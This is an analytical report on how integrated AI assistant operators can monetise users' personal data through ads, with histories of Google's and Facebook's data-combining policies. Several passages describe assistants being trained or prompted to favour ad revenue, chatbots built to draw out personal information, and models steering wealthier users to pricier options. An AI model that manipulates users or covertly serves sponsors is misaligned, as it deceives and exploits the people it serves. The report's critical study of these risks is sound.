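# Using Personal Data for Advertising When One Firm Runs an AI Assistant and Designs Its Model and Prompts

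## How a firm that builds and runs an assistant can earn money from personal data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa+ are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. They use large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text to produce replies. Every reply takes computing power and many users pay nothing, so several firms have turned to advertising, which already pays for search engines and social networks.

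*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of tracking on chat sites, points out that a search query is usually a few keywords, whereas a chatbot prompt can describe medical symptoms, a legal dispute or money trouble in full sentences. A firm that runs the assistant and also sells ads can profit from these details. It also has some control over how much people disclose, much more than an ordinary website has.

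### Four roles

An assistant with ads involves four jobs. The operator runs the service and holds the records of its use. The model developer trains the model. Somebody writes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins, which users don't normally see. The fourth job is selling the ads.

Different firms can develop an assistant's model, write its system prompt and sell its advertising. For example, a recipe site might add a chatbot by renting a model from a developer, writing its own system prompt, and letting an outside advertising network fill a box under the answers. The developer doesn't know who the site's users are, the network can't change the wording of the answers, and the site can't retrain the model. Making all of these parts favour a sponsor would take agreements between the companies, which leave records. An integrated assistant is one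 whose operator also develops the model and writes the system prompt. If that operator also sells the advertising, it can make the same changes with only an internal decision.

A firm may both build and run an assistant for reasons unrelated to personal data. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares a merged developer and deployer with two separate firms, and describes a trade-off that doesn't involve advertising. The merged firm pays no licence fee, so it gets a better return on adapting the model, but it is tied to its own model even when a newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt.

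### One conversation, two kinds of advertising

Suppose a man asks an assistant which running shoes to buy. In September he asked it for a plan for his first marathon, and in October he asked for help with a letter accepting a much better-paid job.

Contextual advertising uses only the current query or conversation. A user who asks about running shoes might see an ad for a shoe shop, as might anyone else who typed the same question. Personalised advertising draws on stored information about the user. If the system connects his question with stored details about his salary and a race he plans to run, it might show him an ad for a $250 racing shoe or a package trip to a marathon abroad.

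Microsoft makes a similar distinction for Copilot. Its generic ads depend on the most recent content of the current conversation, while personalised ads may use chat history, saved memories and other Microsoft data that the user has chosen to share.

The boundary between contextual and personalised advertising is less clear than it sounds, because a conversation can be long. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* described Microsoft's plan for a Copilot ad feature that would use the whole session instead of just the latest prompt. If the runner had mentioned the race and the job in the same session, a purely contextual system could also have picked the expensive shoe.

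### Where the firm can act

During training, developers score a model's replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A firm could include ad revenue in the score, or something that tends to rise with it, such as the length of conversations. The model would then learn to favour replies that earn money, without any written instruction for a court or a journalist to find. Outsiders have little means of checking whether any firm does this. In a Copilot FAQ from May 2026, Microsoft says that it trains AI on conversations and on people's interactions with ads, except for users who opt out and certain excluded groups. The people who train the model can therefore use this data, but the statement doesn't establish what they train the model to do.

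Changing the system prompt is much quicker. The firm can add one sentence telling the model to mention partner brands or to ask about budget before answering, and the change can take effect in every conversation the same day. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, list the system prompt among the places where commercial influence can enter unseen, since users never see how the software assembles the model's instructions. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) found that chatbots instructed to gather personal information got more of it from participants.

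An assistant's memory, the facts and past chats it stores for later conversations, lets a firm use what a customer said in one request to sell them something another day. Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a hungry customer who sees a Papa Johns ad on an Alexa device. Alexa already has the customer's favourite toppings from past conversations, offers a large pepperoni and places the order. This is convenient, and it is also personalised advertising combined with a way to buy.

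Stored context can change recommendations even when nobody is selling anything. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models the same shopping requests on behalf of 32 invented people, with a fixed list of 200 flights, insurance plans or graduate programmes to choose from. The people differed in traits such as wealth, health and employment, which the models could look up in a profile or infer from emails. Eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier people without being instructed to. Withholding the financial details nearly closed the gap on flights. The largest effect, $198 on flights, came from Claude Opus 4.8, whose developer, Anthropic, keeps ads out of its assistant. So a tilt towards expensive products is poor evidence of an advertising motive. But many models can already tailor recommendations this way, so a firm with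 that motive might only need to leave the behaviour uncorrected.

The assistant can also ask users questions to learn more about them. Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, analyze a platform that chooses its follow-up questions for their advertising value. In their example, which also concerns running shoes, a user is equally likely to be any of four types: a beginner trail runner, an experienced trail runner, a beginner road runner or an experienced road runner. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. Another sells road shoes for beginners and values a sale at $30. Given each type's chance of buying, an ad shown without asking a question first is worth $15 on average to the trail-shoe seller and $9 to the road-shoe seller.

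Now the platform first offers a clickable line saying that the user wants trail shoes. The slot is worth $30 to the trail seller for the half of users who click, and $18 to the road seller for the half who don't, so its average value rises from $15 to $24. A more intrusive line, saying that the user is an experienced trail runner, raises the average only to $20.25, because three in four users don't click and the platform learns little about them.

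How much of this the platform keeps depends on competition among sellers. In an ordinary second-price auction, where the winner pays what the slot is worth to the runner-up, the platform would collect $9 without a question and nothing after the trail question, because each answer leaves only one interested seller. To profit from the extra knowledge, it needs several sellers competing for the same sort of runner. The question may also help the user, who presumably doesn't want to read about the wrong shoes. Bhawalkar and Wang work at Google Research, and the paper says that it makes no claims about concrete plans of its authors' employers. It also notes that most popular search engines have policies against letting commercial interest shape their suggested queries. Qiu and Mei note that Perplexity, an AI search service, tried sponsored follow-up questions and has reportedly dropped them.

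The firm then chooses which ad to show. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* describes someone who asks why a pool is green and how to clean it. The query is barely commercial, but the AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, suggests vacuuming, and Google shows ads for pool vacuums based on the query and summary together. The firm's own model has therefore written part of the text that the ad system uses. Google's description doesn't suggest that it words summaries with ads in mind, and OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. But an integrated firm decides for itself whether to keep answers separate from ads.

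An assistant's logs can remain long after a conversation ends. Google (2026) keeps Gemini app activity for 18 months by default, and keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, records of what Alexa did and which products a customer searched for may remain after the customer deletes a transcript. Firms can use such logs for profiling, which means inferring a person's traits, interests or likely behaviour from data about them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) argues that routine prompts are enough to build a detailed profile without the tracking cookies that older ad systems relied on. It also warns that data protection law gives people much weaker rights over what a firm infers about them than over the data it collects from them.

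### When using the data pays

A firm that can do all this still has to decide whether it is worth doing. Using personal data for ads pays when

added ad revenue > (users lost × value of each user) + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

"Added" means compared with contextual ads, which the firm could sell anyway.

This example uses invented annual figures. An assistant has 10 million users, and personalisation adds $3 of ad revenue for each user who stays. The firm loses 200,000 users, at a cost of $20 each, and estimates a 5% chance of a $200 million fine.

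- Gain: 9.8 million × $3 = $29.4 million.
- Users lost: 200,000 × $20 = $4 million.
- Expected penalty: 5% × $200 million = $10 million.

The firm makes a net gain of $15.4 million, and would break even if just under 9% of its users left. If the chance of the fine rose to 15% and everything else stayed the same, the policy would lose money. The real value of the $3 figure has to be estimated from evidence, and some of the best comes from Apple's tracking prompt.

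Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026) find the same kind of condition for a shopping site in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*. The site earns an extra commission, c, if it ranks the more expensive of two pairs of headphones first, and loses L if the customer is dissatisfied. When c is smaller than L, the site does best by following the customer's stated preference. Once c reaches L, the site has no reason to rank the cheaper pair first for any customer.

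The inequality leaves out users who stay but say less. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), an economic model of assistants that sell both ads and subscriptions, treats this as a loss of quality, because a business user who hides details from the ad system also hides them from the assistant and gets worse advice. The paper cites a survey of 1,000 American assistant users in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. If 27% of the remaining users in the invented example switched it off and earned the firm nothing extra, the gain would fall to about $21.5 million, still above the $14 million cost. Users' behaviour may differ from their survey answers.

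A firm can also measure the revenue side of the inequality more easily than the other side. It can estimate the revenue by showing personalised ads to some users and contextual ads to others for a few weeks. Lost trust may take years to show up, and a fine may never come. A manager with quarterly targets will probably give more weight to the revenue.

### Why the model supplier has no use for the profile

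The recipe site's model supplier charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so the same text costs the same whether the cook is a student or a surgeon. The supplier sells no ads aimed at either of them, so a profile of the cook would not increase what it charges. It does have a commercial interest in longer conversations, but it gains just as much from those that contain nothing personal.

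An integrated firm with an ad business collects on the profile directly. It can charge advertisers for a better match, use the match again next month, and improve the model or the prompt that produced the disclosure. It never has to hand over the data to do so. Google's Gemini notice says that the company does not sell personal information to anyone, and a firm could truthfully say that while earning a great deal from personal information, because what it sells is the chance to reach the person. (By default Google does not use Gemini app chats for ads.)

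Having a separate firm develop the model removes only part of the incentive to use personal data for advertising. A recipe site that runs an assistant on another firm's model can't train the model for that purpose, but it still holds its cooks' records, writes the prompt and can sell personalised ads.

### What speaks for integration

When an operator relies on outside advertising and analytics companies, their code often runs on the chat page. *Penny for Your Prompts* describes how a tracking script reads the conversation's title, and on some platforms the prompt, and sends this data to the tracker's server, which can link it to the user's identity. A firm with its own ad system and measurement tools has less need for such scripts, so it can keep more of this data away from other companies.

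A firm that both builds and runs an assistant has less need to share personal data with outside companies, but it may still share it. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found fifteen chatbots that shared conversation addresses or chat identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media services. Users are protected from such sharing when the firm chooses to keep outside companies out, and doing both jobs itself makes that choice easier.

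An integrated firm also has good reason to limit its own use of personal data, because it loses users if it drives them away. An outside ad network that misuses a recipe site's data may lose one client among thousands, while the site loses its readers. An integrated firm earns the ad revenue and also bears the loss when users leave. It may have other businesses to protect too, such as an office suite or phones. This is probably the strongest restraint that doesn't depend on a regulator, but it works only on practices that users notice. People who never learn why they were shown an expensive shoe have no reason to leave over it. It also doesn't protect users who are harmed but stay, because the firm doesn't bear that harm.

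In the model of Ji and colleagues, advertising can make it profitable to offer useful service to people who would get none if the platform earned money only from subscriptions. But it also makes mid-range plans worse. Subscribers to the ad-free plan then have a poorer alternative, so the platform can charge them more for the same service. Under some conditions, a moderate limit on ads leaves consumers as a whole better off than either a ban or no limit. The model assumes a platform with no competitors, so its results, especially the price effects, may not hold in a market with several platforms.

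### Which assistants carried ads in December 2026

In *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, Zoltan (2026) checked the companies' own pages on 6 December 2026, and the table mostly follows that check. The Alexa entry also draws on *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), in which Amazon promotes its shopping, browsing and purchase records to advertisers, along with the conversation. Fortune (2025) reported Elon Musk's view that when someone asks Grok, the assistant from his company xAI, to solve a problem, "advertising the specific solution would be ideal at that point". Sixteen months later, Zoltan found no launch of ads in Grok.

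| Assistant | Ads in December 2026 | What feeds them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, below answers on the Free and Go plans | Current chat and rough location; with personalisation on, also past chats, memory and ad clicks |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | Current chat; with personalisation on, also chat history, memories and other Microsoft data |
| Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | Yes, in Search | The search and, for AI Overviews, the generated answer; with personalisation on, also the Google ad profile |
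| Gemini app | No; a job advert reported on 1 December sought someone to add them | Nothing; chats do not feed Google's ads by default |
| Meta AI | None in the chat | Chats shape ads on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea |
| Amazon Alexa+ and Alexa for Shopping | Yes, including ads that complete a purchase | The conversation, plus shopping, browsing and purchase records |
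| Grok | Announced in August 2025, no launch found | Not known |
| Perplexity | No, phased out in late 2025 | Nothing |
| Claude | No, under a pledge of February 2026 | Nothing |

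## Google: from search advertising to ads in AI answers

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page distrusted advertising before they founded Google. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) explained how the prototype search engine they had as doctoral students at Stanford ranked pages. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

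In their prototype, for example, a search for "cellular phone" put a study of how phone calls distract drivers near the top, because PageRank, their method of scoring a page by the links leading to it, gave the study a high score. They wrote that a search engine that sold phone ads would have had trouble defending that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine failed to return an airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to its name, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary.

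In their 1998 paper on Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page worried most about hidden bias. A search engine could rank friendly companies slightly higher and competitors slightly lower, and even experts would struggle to detect it. Brin and Page called for a competitive search engine that was transparent and stayed in the academic world. Google became a company later that year.

The appendix covers how results are ranked and doesn't discuss personal data. Personalisation appears elsewhere in the paper as a research goal. Brin and Page planned to take account of a searcher's location, and simple experiments had suggested that they could weight PageRank towards a user's bookmarks. Page's biographical note lists "personal data mining" among his interests. The founders thought ads would spoil search, and they didn't discuss using personalisation to sell them.

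### Ads that needed only the query

Google began selling text ads in 2000 and opened AdWords, a self-service system, that October. Privacy International cites the launch when it warns readers not to rely on an AI firm's statement that it has no interest in ads.

An AdWords advertiser chose keywords, and its ad appeared beside the results when someone searched for them. From 2002 advertisers could bid for each click, and Google ranked each ad by its bid multiplied by how often people clicked it. Suppose one florist bids $2 and 1 in 100 people click, while another bids $1.20 and 3 in 100 click. Over a thousand showings the first bid is worth $20 and the second $36, so the second florist's ad ranks higher.

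This partly addressed the 1998 concern, because the ads were separate from the results and Google earned more from ads that people wanted. The advertising was almost purely contextual, since the system could work without any information about the person beyond the search query.

### DoubleClick and a promise with a condition

DoubleClick placed banner ads on other companies' websites. It used a cookie, a small file that gives a browser an identifying number. Whenever the browser loaded a page with a DoubleClick ad, the company received the number and the page's address. Over time it built a list of sites the browser had visited, without a name attached. In 1999 DoubleClick bought a firm that held the names, addresses and catalogue purchases of American households, and planned to combine the two sets of records. It backed down in March 2000 after a public outcry.

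In April 2007 Google announced that it would buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion, and critics asked whether it would try the same thing with its own accounts. That September, Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, told a Senate antitrust subcommittee that DoubleClick's customer contracts prevented Google from merging the data. The Federal Trade Commission cleared the purchase in December by four votes to one. It did not impose a data separation rule, which would have barred Google from using data gathered for one service for another purpose. The majority wrote that it had no legal authority to impose conditions unrelated to competition.

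Google also promised users in its privacy policy that it would not combine information from DoubleClick's cookies with personally identifiable information unless they opted in. This promise was firmer than the terms Drummond had described, which came from contracts with other companies that Google could renegotiate.

In March 2012 Google replaced more than 60 product policies with one main policy, and said that it would treat a signed-in person as a single user across all its products. The separate policies had prevented Google from using search history and YouTube activity in its other services. Google gave the example of a woman who searches for recipes. Under the old rules, it could not use those searches to suggest cooking videos to her on YouTube. People who disliked the change could sign out or stop using Google, but they couldn't keep the old terms. The new policy kept the sentence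 about DoubleClick.

In June 2016, Google removed the commitment in its privacy policy not to combine DoubleClick cookie data with personally identifiable information without users' opt-in consent. The new text said that, depending on users' account settings, Google might associate their activity on other sites and apps with their personal information to improve its services and ads. Existing account holders saw a notice asking them to agree, while new accounts had the setting on by default. Google said the change was entirely optional and that it had designed the old system before people routinely switched between phones and computers.

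Oracle, a rival that also sold advertising data, described the effect in a submission to Britain's competition authority. It said Google had previously kept two profiles of each user, one from its own services and one from sites carrying DoubleClick and Google Analytics cookies, and could now join them. Oracle also said those cookies were on nearly 80% of websites. Its account of what Google joined fits the change in the policy, but the 80% figure calls for more caution because Oracle had a competitive reason to pick a large number.

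Whether Google broke its word depends on which of its statements is considered. At a hearing in July 2020, the congresswoman Val Demings reminded Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that Congress had been told the data could not be merged, and that Google had merged it anyway. Australia's consumer regulator sued over the 2016 notice and lost in December 2022, when a federal court found that Google had acted only with its account holders' informed consent and had not misled them.

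Both positions seem right by their own standards. Google did ask existing users, as its policy required. But lawmakers had heard in 2007 that the data couldn't be merged, and nine years later Google merged it by changing the wording of its policy and giving notice, without needing any regulator's permission. For new users, the opt-in had become an opt-out. Regulators later wanted more than assurances, as shown by the conditions on Google's purchase of Fitbit and Google's commitments to the German competition authority.

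### How an ad gets into an AI answer

Google now puts ads around and inside its AI Overview summaries, and in AI Mode, a version of search in which people can ask follow-up questions. According to PPC Land's *Google's new AI search ad formats reshape how brands reach buyers*, AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by Google's 2026 developer conference.

Ads above and below an AI Overview go through Google's existing auction. For an ad to appear inside the Overview, Google's systems must also detect commercial intent, and the ad must be relevant to both the query and the Overview's text. The ad must then win the auction.

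Advertisers have less control over ads in AI summaries than they had over search ads in 2000. To be eligible, they have to use Google's automated matching, which looks beyond the keywords they pick. They can't buy space only in the summaries or keep their ads out of them, and Google doesn't report separately on how those ads perform. Advertisers would therefore have very little evidence for judging whether summaries favour certain products, and outside researchers would have even less.

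In 2000, only the user's words triggered an ad, but now the wording of the summary also helps determine which sellers can compete. In the green pool example, suppose vacuum sellers pay $2 a click and test strip sellers pay 20 cents. A summary that recommends vacuuming lets the vacuum sellers compete for the ad slot, while one that recommends only testing the water may not.

Google keeps ads out of its AI summaries on sensitive subjects, including healthcare, finance, politics, gambling and alcohol. This limit matters because people may disclose a lot about these subjects and advertisers may pay a lot for ads on them. It applies only to ads inside the summary, while ads above and below it follow the ordinary rules.

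Google began testing ads in AI Mode in May 2025, and a year later it gave its model a larger role in them. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants their house to smell like a spa or a rainy forest. The Gemini model writes an ad that highlights the product features relevant to that request, and adds an explanation of the product that Google calls "independent". The explanation is independent only of the advertiser, since Google's model writes it and Google collects the fee for the ad.

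In another format, a paid entry can appear within a list of recommendations, for example among the best language apps for a trip. In 1998, Brin and Page criticised a similar practice by OpenText, a search engine that reportedly sold companies the top place in its results, because users couldn't tell who had paid. Google labels its paid entries "Sponsored", but this informs people only if they notice the label.

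Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, quotes Google as saying that people click sponsored and unpaid items in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates, and wonders whether the same holds for text links. Similar rates could mean that the paid products are just as useful or that users don't notice which ones are paid, and the available figures don't settle the question.

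Schwartz also reports that Google introduced "multiturn" ads in the United States in October 2026. These ads can appear after a user asks follow-up questions, when the user may already have given a budget, a deadline and a reason for buying, none of which would have fitted in a keyword search.

### Gmail, Photos and the October 2026 clause

Google can draw on more than the conversation. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes an optional feature that connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to the Gemini app, the company's standalone assistant. The app can then find a detail in an old email or combine facts from several sources. In January 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* offered paying subscribers a similar link between AI Mode and their Gmail and Photos. According to a Google help page, they also had to leave on search personalisation and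 the setting that records their web and app activity.

The Gemini app had no ads, but AI Mode did, which raised the question of whether Google would use the emails for advertising. PhoneArena's *Google Search’s AI Mode just got a new superpower* reported that Google had promised not to use the personal data to show ads. The article doesn't quote the promise, so Google may never have made it in those terms. BGR's *Say Goodbye To Generic Results* noted that Google's announcement didn't explain how the feature would affect ads.

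By October, Google was testing AI Mode ads that used hints from Gmail, Calendar and Photos, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Google testet AI-Mode-Anzeigen mit Daten aus Gmail und Fotos*. Google's policy had said that it did not personalise ads using content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The version of 16 October kept that sentence but added an exception. According to Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, the rule now applies "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to Google services that carry personalised ads. Osmundson (2026) explains the change to advertisers in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*.

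*Google makes a privacy policy exception* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for restaurants near a hotel. Search finds the reservation in Gmail and suggests places nearby. Under the new clause, Google may use signals from that exchange to choose ads. Google says that it still doesn't scan inboxes to choose ads, and that it doesn't give advertisers a user's name or email address without permission. Even if both statements are true, a restaurant can still pay to reach someone whose hotel booking was in an email.

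Shah calls the promise about Gmail and Photos one of Google's longest-standing, but Google scanned the text of emails to choose ads from Gmail's launch in 2004 until 2017, when it announced that it would stop. The unqualified Gmail promise lasted about nine years, roughly as long as Google kept DoubleClick's records separate.

Users can disconnect the apps, but according to Shah, AI Mode then stops giving personalised answers, and Google can go on using what it has already saved unless the user also deletes it on another page. Zoltan lists a separate switch for personalised ads, in a menu called My Ad Center. The switch presumably covers these signals too, so someone who knows about it could keep personalised answers and turn off personalised ads.

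On 23 November Google announced that users could also connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode (Stein, 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*). Wallet came first, and Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, expected the other two within weeks. Google doesn't use Gemini chats for ads by default, but a user who connects them to AI Mode gives a service with personalised ads access to them. Zoltan advises readers who want to keep their chats out of advertising not to connect them.

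### From "no current plans" to a job listing

In December 2025 the trade magazine Adweek reported that Google had told advertising clients it would bring ads to the Gemini app in 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's account of the story, the sources were unnamed agency buyers, and Google had shown them no prototype and left formats and prices unclear. Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, called the claims inaccurate. He wrote that the app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that". PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout* reports that marketers immediately noticed the word "current".

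By April 2026, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, had said that the company was open to ads in Gemini and that formats that worked in AI Mode might carry over, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026). EMARKETER's *Google’s eyes long-rumored Gemini ad debut* reports that Nick Fox, the senior vice president in charge of search, also said ads might come to Gemini. On 1 December 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported that Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app.

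After the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed "GeminiApp Ads" in the job title to "GeminiApp Monetization" but left the description unchanged. A spokesperson declined to comment and referred the Bureau to the April remarks. The anonymous buyers of 2025 seem to have been right that Google was moving toward ads in the app, but they were wrong about the date, since the app still had no ads on 6 December 2026. Taylor's denial may have been accurate on the day, but it was never a commitment, and anyone who read it as one could rely on it for only about four months.

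The listing calls for models that combine clues from several messages, infer when a person may be about to buy something, and match that person with advertisers' offers. The runner from the previous section, for example, might ask about sore knees, then mention that his shoes are two years old, then ask how many weeks remain until his race. Although he never asked for shoes, a system reading all three messages could conclude that he will need a pair soon.

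If such a system used only the current conversation, it would still count as contextual advertising. Horne does not say whether Google would also use saved memories or connected apps. The listing is therefore good evidence that Google wants to use what people say to infer what they will buy, but weak evidence about how much stored data it would use. Google also asks in the listing that paid content be safe and easy to tell apart from other content.

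The employer matters as much as the task. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, so advertising work would sit inside the model developer. An advertising team elsewhere in the company would have to ask DeepMind for a change to the model. A director inside DeepMind, whose success probably depends on ad income, would work alongside the people who decide what training rewards. Google could always have ordered such cooperation, since it owns both sides, but this arrangement makes it routine. (Google also supplies Gemini models to Apple, where it doesn't run the assistant.)

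Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, writes that Google's plan to use chat data for ads in Gemini breaks its public privacy commitments. The evidence is a job advert, which isn't enough to support that claim. Google would have to change its published terms before using Gemini chats for ads by default.

### Google's case

Google argues mainly that the ads are relevant. It says people find ads in AI Overviews helpful because they can reach a suitable business when they need one. This must often be true, since someone with a green pool may well want a vacuum. But Google offers little evidence. For the ads, it cites internal data from 2024 without giving any figures. It also cites a survey it commissioned of 13,189 online shoppers who already used AI Mode or AI Overviews, in which 75% said they decided faster and more confidently with AI Mode. The questions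 were about the product rather than the ads, so the results can't show that the ads helped.

Google's *Privacy Policy* also points to the company's controls. Users can search without an account, browse in a private mode, and adjust what Google saves and how it uses that data. They can also choose whether to connect Gmail to AI Mode, whereas Google offered no comparable choice in 2012. But controls only help if they do what people expect. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury awarded about $425 million to users whose data Google had kept collecting through other companies' apps after they switched off a Google activity setting. Google said it would appeal.

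Pichai argued in the New York Times in May 2019 that privacy should not be a luxury good, and that a small share of users' data supports the ads that keep Google's products free. Free access is a strong argument for having ads, since a student who can't afford a subscription gains a lot from a free assistant. It is a weaker argument for using Gmail data to choose the ads, because Google funded free search for years with ads matched to queries. Its strength depends on how much more the ads earn with personal data, and Google hasn't published that figure for AI Mode.

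### Intent, pressure or opportunity

The early record suggests that Google did not plan this from the start. Its founders argued against advertising in 1998. Google also waited eight years after closing its purchase of DoubleClick to link DoubleClick's browsing records to people's names, and it probably would have acted sooner if that had been the reason for the purchase. However, Google has said since April 2026 that it is open to ads in Gemini, and it is now hiring someone to build them.

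Competitive pressure explains much of the timing. In August 2010 the Wall Street Journal described an internal Google document from 2008 on how far the company should go in profiting from its data about people. The newspaper reported that Google had held back for fear of a backlash, but that the growth of Facebook and of smaller tracking firms was forcing it to act. The recent sequence looks similar. PYMNTS's *Google Denies Report It Plans to Bring Ads to AI Chatbot Gemini* cites reports from May 2025 that Google was placing ads in other firms' chatbots to protect its search business. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by April Google's executives had gone from denying plans for ads in Gemini to being open to them.

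Pressure can't fully explain Google's decisions. It put ads in AI Overviews in 2024 and began testing them in AI Mode in 2025, before ChatGPT had any, although Microsoft's chatbot had carried them since 2023. Dergarabedian attributes the Gemini plan to heavy losses of revenue from traditional search but gives no figures, and EMARKETER says Fox's remarks followed strong first-quarter earnings. A company in that position may fear losing its lead, but it doesn't need ads in Gemini to survive.

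Opportunity best explains which data Google chose to use. In 2012, 2016 and 2026, Google already held records it had gathered while providing other services, and the main obstacle to using them was a sentence in its own policy. The 2017 decision on Gmail is the best evidence that Google doesn't always use the data it holds for advertising. It gave up a source of advertising data that it had used for 13 years, though no court had ordered it to. By then the data was doing Google more harm than good, because it was trying to sell a paid version of Gmail to businesses and some of them wrongly believed that it scanned their mail for ads too.

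## Facebook and WhatsApp: combining data across services

In August 2016, two months after Google dropped its promise about DoubleClick's records, Facebook made a similar change to WhatsApp's terms. The European Commission and the competition authorities in Germany and India each later acted against the company, on different grounds and with very different results.

Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, a messaging app, for about $19 billion in February 2014. WhatsApp carried no advertising, and users needed only a phone number to open an account. Jan Koum, one of its founders, told users that nothing would change for them, and wrote a month later that he wouldn't have made the deal if it had meant changing the company's values. In April an official at the US Federal Trade Commission warned both firms that WhatsApp would still have to keep its privacy promises after the sale.

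According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), Facebook told the Commission, which reviews large mergers for harm to competition, that it would be unable to match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts reliably and automatically. It wrote this in its merger notification and again in reply to a question.

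Combining data means joining records about one person from separate services into one profile, which requires something that both sets of records share. Phone numbers work well because people keep them for years, and many Facebook users had given theirs to Facebook. If Facebook holds a number with a name attached and WhatsApp holds the same number without one, a simple lookup connects the two accounts.

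The Commission cleared the purchase in October 2014. On advertising, it reasoned that even if Facebook collected WhatsApp data to target ads, other companies would still sell targeted ads and plenty of valuable data would remain outside Facebook's control.

### The 2016 terms and the 2017 fine

In August 2016, WhatsApp's new terms allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities, and Facebook could use the linked data for advertising. Legally India's *Supreme Court hears the WhatsApp-Facebook Data Sharing Case* (2017) also includes contact lists and profile pictures among the data that WhatsApp could now share. WhatsApp had finished encrypting messages that April so that neither company could read them. Existing users could opt out of having their data shared for advertising.

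The Commission then re-examined Facebook's 2014 statements and found that automatic matching had already been technically possible when Facebook made them, and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for two infringements, one for each misleading statement. The law allowed a fine of up to 1% of turnover, and the Commission set a lower figure partly because Facebook admitted the breach and gave up its right to a hearing. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The Commission called them "at least negligent", which leaves open whether they were deliberate.

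The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memo *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017) notes that the fine was far larger than the few earlier penalties of this kind. It was still less than 0.5% of Facebook's 2016 revenue.

The fine encouraged companies to give merger officials accurate information, but it did not change how Facebook could use the data or give companies a reason to keep data from two services separate. Facebook kept WhatsApp because the Commission had also considered in 2014 what would happen if accounts could be matched, and had still approved the merger. The Commission also said its decision to impose the fine was unrelated to privacy. Pressure from data protection authorities had more effect, leading Facebook to suspend its use of WhatsApp data for ads in Europe in November 2016.

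### The German order of 2019

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had been investigating Facebook since March 2016. Its order of February 2019 dealt with the combining itself.

The Bundeskartellamt (2019) objected to Facebook adding data from elsewhere to its users' accounts. Some of this data came from the company's other services: WhatsApp, Instagram, the Oculus virtual reality headsets and a photo-filter app called Masquerade. The rest came from outside websites and apps that contained Facebook's code. A page with a "Like" button began sending data to Facebook as soon as it loaded, even if the visitor didn't click the button. Pages that used Facebook's analytics service sent data without any visible sign.

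Suppose the marathon runner from the earlier examples follows running clubs on Instagram and reads about knee surgery on a clinic's website that has a "Like" button. Facebook could link both activities to his account and let a maker of knee braces advertise to him, even though he never told Facebook about either.

The authority did not object to Facebook's use of data about what people did on Facebook itself. It reasoned that users of a social network know the network will use such data to some extent, but that many did not know Facebook also used data from other sources.

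Facebook argued that users had agreed to all of this when they clicked "Sign up" and accepted its terms. The Bundeskartellamt replied that the agreement wasn't voluntary, because people who refused had practically no other social network to use. It counted 23 million daily Facebook users in Germany and put the company's share of the social network market at more than 95% by that measure. The figure depends on excluding Snapchat, YouTube and Twitter, which the authority considered only partial substitutes. It argued that even with them included, Facebook's share would still be very high if Instagram and WhatsApp were counted as part of the same group.

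The authority still had to explain why bad privacy terms were a matter for competition law, which usually deals with high prices and with harm to rivals. Its argument had four steps:

1. A dominant company may not exploit its customers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already held that it can do so through unfair contract terms as well as through excessive prices.
2. To judge whether terms about data are unfair, an authority can measure them against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.
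3. Facebook's terms failed that test, since users had not freely consented and the company had no other sufficient justification.
4. Facebook was dominant, so by imposing those terms it abused its position.

The authority also saw harm to rivals. More detailed profiles made Facebook's advertising space more valuable, and competitors couldn't collect anything comparable.

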